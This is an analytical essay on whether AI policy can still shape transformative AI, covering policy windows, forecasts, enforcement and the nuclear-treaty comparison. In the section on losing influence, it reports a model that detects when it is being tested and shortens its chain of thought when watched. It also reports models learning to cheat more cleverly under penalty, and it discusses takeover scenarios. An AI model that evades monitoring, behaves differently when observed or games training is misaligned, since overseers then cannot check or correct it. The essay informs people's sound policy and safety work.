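# Is it too late to influence AI policy before transformative AI?

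## What would it mean for AI policy to come too late?

AI policy is the body of laws, institutions, norms and company rules that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it takes years to write and bring into force, and AI changes faster than that. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, describes this gap as a fundamental mismatch. Some people infer that laws, institutions and safety work begun today cannot affect how the most powerful AI systems turn out. Others think that there is still time, that a missed chance will recur, or that such systems are so distant that haste is the greater danger. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use "too late" for at least three different claims.

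### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes three ways AI could qualify. It might be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that transforms the world. It might be able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned most of its wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the change.

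An AI system would be transformative if it read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments so well that technology sped up as much as it did in the industrial revolution, even if it were hopeless at running a shop. Transformative AI therefore differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. The bar is still very high. A chatbot that saved every office worker an hour a day would make a fortune but fall far short of it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

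An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution, because a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That estimate doesn't specify the most likely year.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI's Astra was one in September 2026. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but was surpassed long ago, so a law that names particular models would soon fail to cover the most capable ones.

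Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations or chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Over a similar period, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of effective compute, which is more than tenfold a year. Better algorithms also weaken rules based on a fixed amount of compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, training a model equivalent to one of today's will take a ninth of the compute in two years, and a threshold set just below today's figure will no longer cover it. The rate of improvement is uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60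 times a year, and at the top of that range the same ninefold fall would take a little over six months.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. It is "full" when no human takes part. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, points to an early version at some frontier laboratories, where engineers report that current models write most of the code for the next ones. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but he declines to call this recursive self-improvement and says that the fully autonomous kind is not happening. Both accounts are consistent with people still taking part but doing less of the work.

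A window is the period in which a given actor can still change the outcome with a given policy or kind of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a binding deal between the United States and China to share the power and resources that come from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. Neither country yet knows which of them will build it first, so both might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it, and could sign such a deal. The window closes once one country has won, because the winner has no reason to sign.

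People in politics often use "policy window" more narrowly, to mean a period when politicians are willing to act. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, uses it this way for the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Political will helps to keep a window open, but so do other conditions. For instance, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a "governance window" that lasts while a few large organisations have much better models than everyone else, because regulators can then focus their rules on those organisations. That window could close even while politicians were willing to act.

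Lead time runs from the start of work on a policy to the day it changes what developers do. If a legislature passes a law in March and developers need not obey it until the following January, the lead time runs to January. Some of this time is hard to cut even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the key American advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results were released, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

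Marginal value is the difference made by one more unit of something, such as a dollar or a month, given what people are already doing. The first independent auditor to examine a model may find a serious flaw, but the fortieth, working from the same checklist, probably won't. Someone deciding whether to become the fortieth should ask what one more auditor would add, which may be close to nothing even if auditing as a whole is very valuable.

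### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a policy too late may mean that it *cannot take effect in time*. Suppose the United States and China open talks on a treaty that would let each side inspect what the other runs in its data centres. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent help would necessarily speed this up much. If the treaty takes five years and transformative AI arrives in three, it will come too late, even though the outcome was still open when talks began and a working treaty would have changed a great deal.

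Or the speaker may mean that *the decisive choices have already been made*. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a case in which acting quickly would not help. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come to about one terabyte for the top open models and fit on a single hard drive. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help cause a catastrophe. A government could order every copy deleted the next morning, and the order would be very valuable if it worked. But thousands of people may have the file, and nobody knows how to verify that they have all erased it, even with ten times as many inspectors. Barnett thinks that much of the difficulty arises even if the developer never publishes the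 model, since ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and a rival government could not confirm that all of them were gone.

A third meaning is that *the effect would be too small to matter*. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a laboratory that hires more people to search for new drugs by hand when AI is about to transform the search. The laboratory will get results in time, and plenty remains to be discovered, but its work will make a difference only until the AI arrives and makes far more discoveries. Similarly, suppose a fourth American state copies a disclosure law that three others already apply to the same few companies. The law takes effect promptly and no earlier decision stands in its way, but the companies already disclose everything it requires. However, Lehane argues that states which converge on the same safeguards can create a de facto national baseline for Congress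 to adopt later. If he is right, the fourth law could be worth more than its direct effect on the companies.

The remedy depends on which claim someone is making. If there is too little lead time, a quicker policy or a slower AI industry would help. If the matter is already decided, only a different policy will help. For example, after a dangerous model has been released, that might mean strengthening the defences of whatever the model could attack. If the effort is too small, the remedy may be a much bigger effort, or the same effort in an area where fewer people are working.

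### What an effort is worth

A simple formula keeps these claims apart:

$$V = p \times d \times S - C$$

V is the value of an effort, p is the chance that it takes effect in time, d is the change it then makes to the outcome, S is what is at stake, and C covers costs and side effects. One can read d as a shift in the probability of a good outcome, and S as the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one.

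"Too late" means that p or d is close to zero. If a policy cannot take effect in time, p is tiny. If the decisive choices have already been made, or the effort is trivial compared with everything else going on, d is tiny.

Both timelines and lead times affect p. Suppose a bill has a one-in-four chance of passing and would need three years to change what developers do, and there is a 40% chance its window stays open that long. If those chances are independent, p is 10%. They may well not be, since a frightening year of AI progress could both speed up the bill and shorten the window.

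A policy can be worth pursuing even if p, its probability of taking effect in time, is low. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a modest reporting rule has an 80% chance of taking effect in time and would then raise the probability of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points, while an ambitious treaty has a 5% chance and would raise it by 4 points. The expected gain is 0.08 percentage points from the rule and 0.2 from the treaty. Although the treaty would almost certainly come too late, its expected benefit before costs is two and a half times that of the rule.

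Two people can also agree on every fact about timing but disagree about whether to bother, because they differ on the size of S. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht reasons that superintelligence could lead to such a wide range of futures, from utopia to dystopia, that any tractable nudge deserves a good deal of attention. Someone who thinks less is at stake could agree with him about how much a nudge would achieve and still spend the money elsewhere.

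Large stakes also make mistakes more harmful, and C includes much more than a budget. *Radical Optionality* warns that acting too early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules. Barnett notes that a state which slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. If those rivals are less careful, the slowdown could lower the chance of a good outcome, a loss on the same scale as the policy's intended benefit.

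### Which policy, and whose?

Whether AI policy would come too late can only be worked out for specific kinds of policy. Kokotajlo's essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* is about the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. A commenter objected that such a point exists only relative to a class of interventions, just as the moment after which a net can no longer stop a falling ball depends on the strength of the net.

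A chip export rule and a new international agency show how much two policies can differ. One government can issue an export rule on its own, and the rule acts on a very concentrated industry. According to Barnett, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the lithography machines. So p can be fairly high. But the rule makes a narrower change, because it keeps chips or chipmaking equipment from some buyers and leaves developers at home free to carry on. It also becomes less effective as chips spread abroad through smuggling and ordinary sales.

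An international agency with inspection powers would need the consent of rivals, who would have to let outsiders check sensitive sites, including military ones. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept this today, though he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Experts on a European panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) took a similar view of global AI governance in general. Most rated strong treaties or global bodies by the end of the decade as highly desirable, but rated their likelihood considerably lower. If such an agency were created, it could bind every major developer, and d might be large.

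So it could be too late for the agency but not for the export rule, even on the same day and under the same forecast. A few years later the reverse might be true, if chips had spread everywhere and a bad accident had made the rivals willing to sign. It also depends on who is acting. An American official can draft an export rule this month, while a legislator in a country that makes neither advanced chips nor the machines that produce them never could, but may be able to help found the agency.

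### The main positions

Some hold that it is already too late to influence AI policy, or that it was never possible. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sums up the essay's message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them".

A larger group thinks the window is closing and governments must act now, but its members agree on little else. Lehane wants mandatory national safety rules, and Barnett wants groundwork, such as tracking chips, that would make later restraint possible. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban without waiting for another warning shot (a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says developers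 should probably slow down now, in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

Others expect the window to reopen when events shock politicians into paying attention. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author runs a think tank in this field, says Anthropic's model Fable 5 briefly opened such a window. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton partly shares this view and partly agrees with those who see the window closing. He has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He has also said that serious regulation may have to wait for an accident like the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'*.

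Some believe that transformative AI is far off, so the main risk is acting too early and making rules for machines nobody yet understands. In 2016, Karnofsky quoted the best-known statement of this view, in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars.

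## Does the chance to shape the outcome end when transformative AI arrives, or earlier, or later?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the chance to influence AI could end years before AI transforms the economy or takes power. People who ask when transformative AI will arrive usually want to know how long they have left to influence it, so he thinks they should ask when this point of no return will come.

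### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use AI timelines to make plans. Someone deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate before starting safety work wants to know if the work will come in time.
2. A plan helps only if it pays off while the planner can still change the outcome.
3. People can lose most of their influence before any AI holds political power, and before familiar milestones such as the world economy doubling in four years or a developer deploying superhuman AGI.
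4. So planners should count back from the loss of influence, whatever date they expect for the takeover or the milestone.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to common sense. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which Kokotajlo supports with imagined cases, so he shows only that influence could run out early.

Kokotajlo imagines a case in which a developer has a superhuman AI agent confined to its own computers, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what people intend. Other developers will soon finish their own agents, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Nobody could stop the AI systems after that, even if they took years to conquer the world. In another case, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down, while safety research falls further behind. In a third, AI that is good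 at little except persuasion makes politics so tribal that governments and companies stop listening to arguments about AI risk, and the people making those arguments may stop thinking clearly themselves.

A critic replying to the essay doubted that any single "point" exists, arguing that people have been losing influence bit by bit for decades, for instance when OpenAI launched, or in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo answered that he measures from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that is gone. His answer makes the definition workable, but the critic's picture of a gradual decline is more useful for policy. Someone proposing a law with a two-year lead time needs to know how much influence will remain in two years, which could be half of what people have now.

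### Four ways to run out of influence

AI research might speed up until institutions can't respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that relative speed matters because AI would speed up technology much more than people. If everything in history had happened ten times faster, including human thought, events would have followed the same course. They compare the AI case to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also point out that one kind of influence would disappear early. Machine learning researchers can now refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but that threat loses most of its force once AI does the research.

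Some evidence suggests that this acceleration has begun. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a study of Anthropic. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Sceptics also noted that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities. And a doubling at one company, on tasks with clear answers, is far less than a century of progress in a decade. A government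 could still reverse this kind of closure by slowing the research, provided it acts while people control the pace, but that wouldn't undo the bad decisions that officials had already made in a hurry.

Developers might also become too rich, or too embedded in the economy, for governments to regulate. Anthropic planned a stock market listing for November 2026 with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. But developers' wealth hasn't stopped the US government from restricting them. The Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both that model and Mythos, as Andrea Miotti recounts in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). This is good evidence that Washington can shut down a leading product, but weaker evidence that Congress could impose lasting costs on the whole industry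 once pension funds and hospitals depend on it.

Societies have reversed this sort of entrenchment before, but slowly. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, the United States started to phase it out in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. The policy eventually worked, but it did not help the people whom lead had already poisoned.

Publishing a model's weights is much harder to undo. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted a link to the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, which is strong evidence that nobody can recall a widely copied model. But no catastrophe followed, because LLaMA couldn't do much damage.

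A government that can't recall a published model can still restrict the next one, so publication ends only part of the chance to shape the outcome. Publication may also preserve another part by making a monopoly on power less likely, even if it makes misuse harder to control. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a handful of people could end up with sole access to superintelligent advice, and they want wider access so long as it doesn't spread dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons.

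Finally, overseers may lose the ability to read AI systems' reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and overseers can check it for signs of cheating. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes two problems that testers found with OpenAI's Astra. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote much less in its chain of thought when the testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a second-hand account of one model, and a shorter chain of thought isn't necessarily deceptive. But Christiano and Wiblin describe a related problem in training, where models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

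Developers could probably reverse this by going back to training methods that leave readable reasoning, or by continuing to use older models. But a company that did so alone might lose customers to rivals with better but less readable models. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law binding every company could remove this disadvantage. Delay would also make other dangers harder to notice in time, because the models' reasoning would be unreadable.

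### Acting before the facts are in

If influence tends to decline, acting early seems wise, but people may not yet know what to do. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

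A toy calculation shows how the two sides of the dilemma trade off. Suppose a policy does one unit of good per unit of influence if it is the right policy, and one unit of harm if it is the wrong one. If *I* is influence and *q* is the chance of picking the right policy, the expected value is:

$$I \times (2q - 1)$$

Suppose governments have 10 units of influence today but only a 55% chance of choosing correctly. Multiplying their influence by the difference between their chances of choosing correctly and incorrectly (55% minus 45%) gives acting now a value of 1. In two years they have 4 units and an 80% chance, so acting is worth 2.4. In four years they have 1 unit and a 95% chance, so acting is worth 0.9. With these invented numbers, waiting two years is best, even though governments will have lost more than half their influence by then.

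The result depends on people learning quickly enough. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that they will. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. If he is right, *q* stays at 55% while influence falls, so waiting two years cuts the value of acting from 1 to 0.4.

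There is a decent reason to share his doubt, because developers can only test models that exist, and experiments on systems whose work people can still check may not reveal how more capable systems will behave. Irving thinks that actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now. But his premise doesn't quite justify a pause. If people can't settle the disputes in time, they also can't be sure that a particular pause would help, and someone who put *q* below 50% would expect it to do harm.

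Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A temporary pause fits that advice fairly well because a government can lift it, whereas publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits it badly. Christiano's proposal to slow down now also fits, since its aim is to give developers the security, governance and risk management they need to slow down later, when it matters more.

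Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that pacing would do nothing about the risk of extinction, because companies would still build superintelligence, only later. He therefore wants governments to prohibit it at home and deter everyone else from building it.

Part of Miotti's case for acting now rests on enforcement. In his essay for Persuasion, he notes that there are few chip suppliers and that large data centres are easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors could therefore find anyone attempting a large training run. But as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, the resources needed for superintelligence may shrink until nobody can monitor them. Miotti thinks this could happen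 within a few years.

This deadline depends little on AI timelines. If superintelligence is 20 years away but inspectors will no longer be able to find the necessary hardware after five, governments that want a ban of this kind have to set it up within five years. A longer forecast wouldn't give them more time. The same reasoning is a problem for Miotti. A ban that left people free to keep improving algorithms would become steadily harder to enforce, so it might have to restrict research as well as the building of superintelligence.

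Critics also fear that a ban would block too many benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, gives the example of AI that could help design a dangerous virus but also help develop a universal vaccine. Miotti says his draft bill would leave other AI development alone. That answers much of the objection if legislators can tell in advance which systems would count as superintelligent. But they would have to decide this before anyone had seen such a system, so they would again face Collingridge's dilemma.

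### What can wait for help from AI

Some influence might survive the arrival of very powerful AI, or even grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who thinks that alignment is the only problem worth working on beforehand. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve everything else. Either way, the sceptic concludes, the other problems can wait. (The milestone here is aligned superintelligence, which is more demanding than transformative AI.)

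*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that preparing now has limited value for some problems, such as nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences, because they will probably come late, although a few people should still develop expertise. Transformative AI could also make some policies easier, including treaties that are impossible before it arrives. AI negotiators might strike a deal between rival countries by exchanging secrets that neither side would tell a human, then forgetting everything except the agreement. Better monitoring might let countries verify promises that they can only take on trust today.

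But the sceptic's argument leaves out the period before aligned superintelligence exists. A political leader or company boss could use less capable AI to take over a country then. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI systems to take power with help from humans who already have some. Once the plotters control the superintelligence, nobody else can use it to restore the old constitution.

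Other problems arise late but can only be solved early. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect who builds drone armies years later. They are also likely to make major agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Presidents also serve for years, and a company may take months to replace its chief executive, so the people in charge during the fastest period of change may already have their jobs when it starts.

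Agreement can also be easier to reach while people are uncertain who will gain power from AI. Almost everyone in the United States might now support a rule that stops any small group from seizing complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will have a reason to oppose the rule and more means to block it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a compromise for some problems, which is to postpone them. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would give them time to consult superintelligent advisers about how to share out space. They would have to agree before anyone launches, so even waiting may need policy work now.

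These arguments show that the sceptic's two branches leave out important cases. For example, an aligned superintelligence could give a dictator excellent advice about sharing power, but the dictator might have no intention of following it. The arguments do not show that early work will succeed.

### If the change takes decades

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that transformative AI will arrive suddenly. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as consequential as electricity and the internet. In an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that AI might be as transformative as electricity or the industrial revolutions, but that it would take decades. He sees many bottlenecks between a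 more capable model and a changed economy, and he thinks people have a lot of collective power to shape what happens along the way.

*At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, sums up one of their essays with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. On this view, transformative AI has no arrival date after which it is too late to make policy. A hospital that adopts an AI system must still train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes, and each step gives regulators a chance to act. Their 2025 piece *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, which expects a sudden change.

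In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was leading. Discussing them, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI doesn't amount to automating them, and that automating tasks needn't mean faster progress, let alone recursive self-improvement. His main precedent was software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and so to remain a bottleneck.

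METR's study of Anthropic, published after Narayanan wrote this, weakens part of his argument. If METR is right, AI assistance has already sped up progress on well-specified tasks at a leading company. But Narayanan's main claim is about the wider economy, which the study doesn't test.

A more serious problem for the slow view is that some dangers could arise without AI spreading through the economy. OpenAI's agents didn't need to be adopted by hospitals or law firms to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Slow adoption would do little to prevent that if the swarm started inside a developer's data centre.

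Narayanan partly accepts this. He says the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that people could lose control if full recursive self-improvement removed it. He thinks recursive self-improvement of this kind is arguably a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. *Iron Makes Iron* also supports laws to keep people in control of how AI companies develop new models, although its author worries that campaigners will treat every use of AI in AI research as dangerous. So even someone who expects AI to spread over decades can think one policy is urgent. Rules on AI in hospitals can develop as hospitals adopt it, but a rule requiring people to take part in AI research has to come before companies remove them from it.

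### The nuclear comparison

With nuclear weapons, the world missed an early chance to control them and got another. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain, France and China followed.

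Twenty-two years after Baruch's speech, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five existing nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared there could be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the treaty in 1991.

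This history is good evidence against giving up after one failure. A proposal that rivals reject today may return in another form, and governments can limit a dangerous technology after it exists. But Baruch's plan would have left no country with nuclear weapons, while the 1968 treaty left five countries with thousands of them. For someone who wants to prevent any superintelligence from existing, as Miotti does, a treaty that arrived after five countries had built one would be a failure.

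Miotti answers doubts about an AI treaty by noting that people had the same doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, so it can't explain the first 23 of those years, when the world got through the Cuban missile crisis, perhaps by luck.

An intelligence explosion might also leave much less time for a second chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine nuclear history running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course. The gap between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to a little over two years, though diplomats would still need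 sleep and legislatures would still need time to vote.

The historian Timothy Garton Ash doubts that even a disaster, an "AI Hiroshima", would unite countries enough to control the danger (*Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, 2026). The failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, the year after Hiroshima, supports his doubt.

The technologies also differ. A bomb doesn't earn its owner money or pursue its own goals. Inspectors enforce the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to produce and impossible to duplicate. Advanced chips resemble these materials closely enough for Miotti's comparison to be useful, but the weights of a finished model don't, because they can be copied. A similar treaty might therefore still stop countries from training new models after several had built dangerous ones, but it couldn't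 account for every copy of the models that already existed.

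## How much time do current forecasts leave?

Forecasts from 2026 leave governments anywhere from about a year to several decades to agree on an AI treaty or pass a law that keeps people involved in AI research. The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events and partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving. None of the main forecasts predicts when transformative AI itself will arrive.

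### What the forecasters are timing

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In April 2026 it was forecasting when an automated coder would arrive, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November the group was focusing on a superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

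*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) uses a simpler and deliberately conservative model to estimate when AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development (R&D).

Larger groups tend to forecast broader milestones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question on "weakly general" AI, which must pass several tests on a computer, and a harder one that also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

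| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median or probability | Conditions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Predates METR's study of Anthropic |
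| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Predates METR's study of Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| February 2026 | Kwa | Over 99% automation of AI R&D | Late 2032 | Compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates |
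| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Only if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Much of the spread arises because the forecasts use different milestones. Adding a robot and some harder tests moves the Metaculus date by four years. Researchers from the same pool gave AI Impacts dates 69 years apart, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers could presumably do every job, so neither date is very robust.

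The condition on the Forecasting Research Institute's median also matters. Its experts gave AGI about an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is only about 40%, and the median without the condition is later than 2050. (Medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly, but this is close enough to show the direction.)

The gap between that panel and the AI Futures Project mostly reflects a disagreement about whether AI research will keep accelerating and whether skill at coding will carry over to other work. Their different milestones can't explain it. Lifland and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is harder than the panel's milestone of beating a 90th-percentile professional at office work, so it ought to come later. The panel answered before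 METR published its study of Anthropic, which may account for some of the gap, but probably not for two decades.

People who expect rapid progress disagree much less about timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### How a trend becomes a date

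Many forecasts of short timelines start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It plots each model's success rate against these times and finds where the fitted curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

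The time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of tasks they can complete as measured by how long those tasks take people, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth has been faster since 2024. METR's January 2026 figures implied a doubling every 89 days, while later estimates from other groups were closer to four months.

To get a date, a forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon is enough. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If automating software engineering takes a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, that is 7.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take until mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or mid-2030 if it doubles every seven. If a working month is enough, the dates are around May 2027 and May 2028, so forecasts based on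 the same measurement can differ by three years.

The measurement is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. METR said in May that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the best models failed very few. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR researchers published in November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks.

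The AI Futures Project previously used time horizons to calculate the effective compute needed for an automated coder. Its forecasters now see two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and experts disagree about whether the time-horizon trend will steepen as models improve.

Since August the group has preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a software engineer. The forecasters estimate how quickly the gain over working without AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles. To take invented numbers, if the uplift is 2 today and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 33, the gain has to grow from 1 to 32. That takes five doublings, or two and a half years if the gain doubles every six months. This method avoids choosing a horizon, but a forecaster still has to decide what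 uplift counts as full automation and measure the uplift that engineers get today.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

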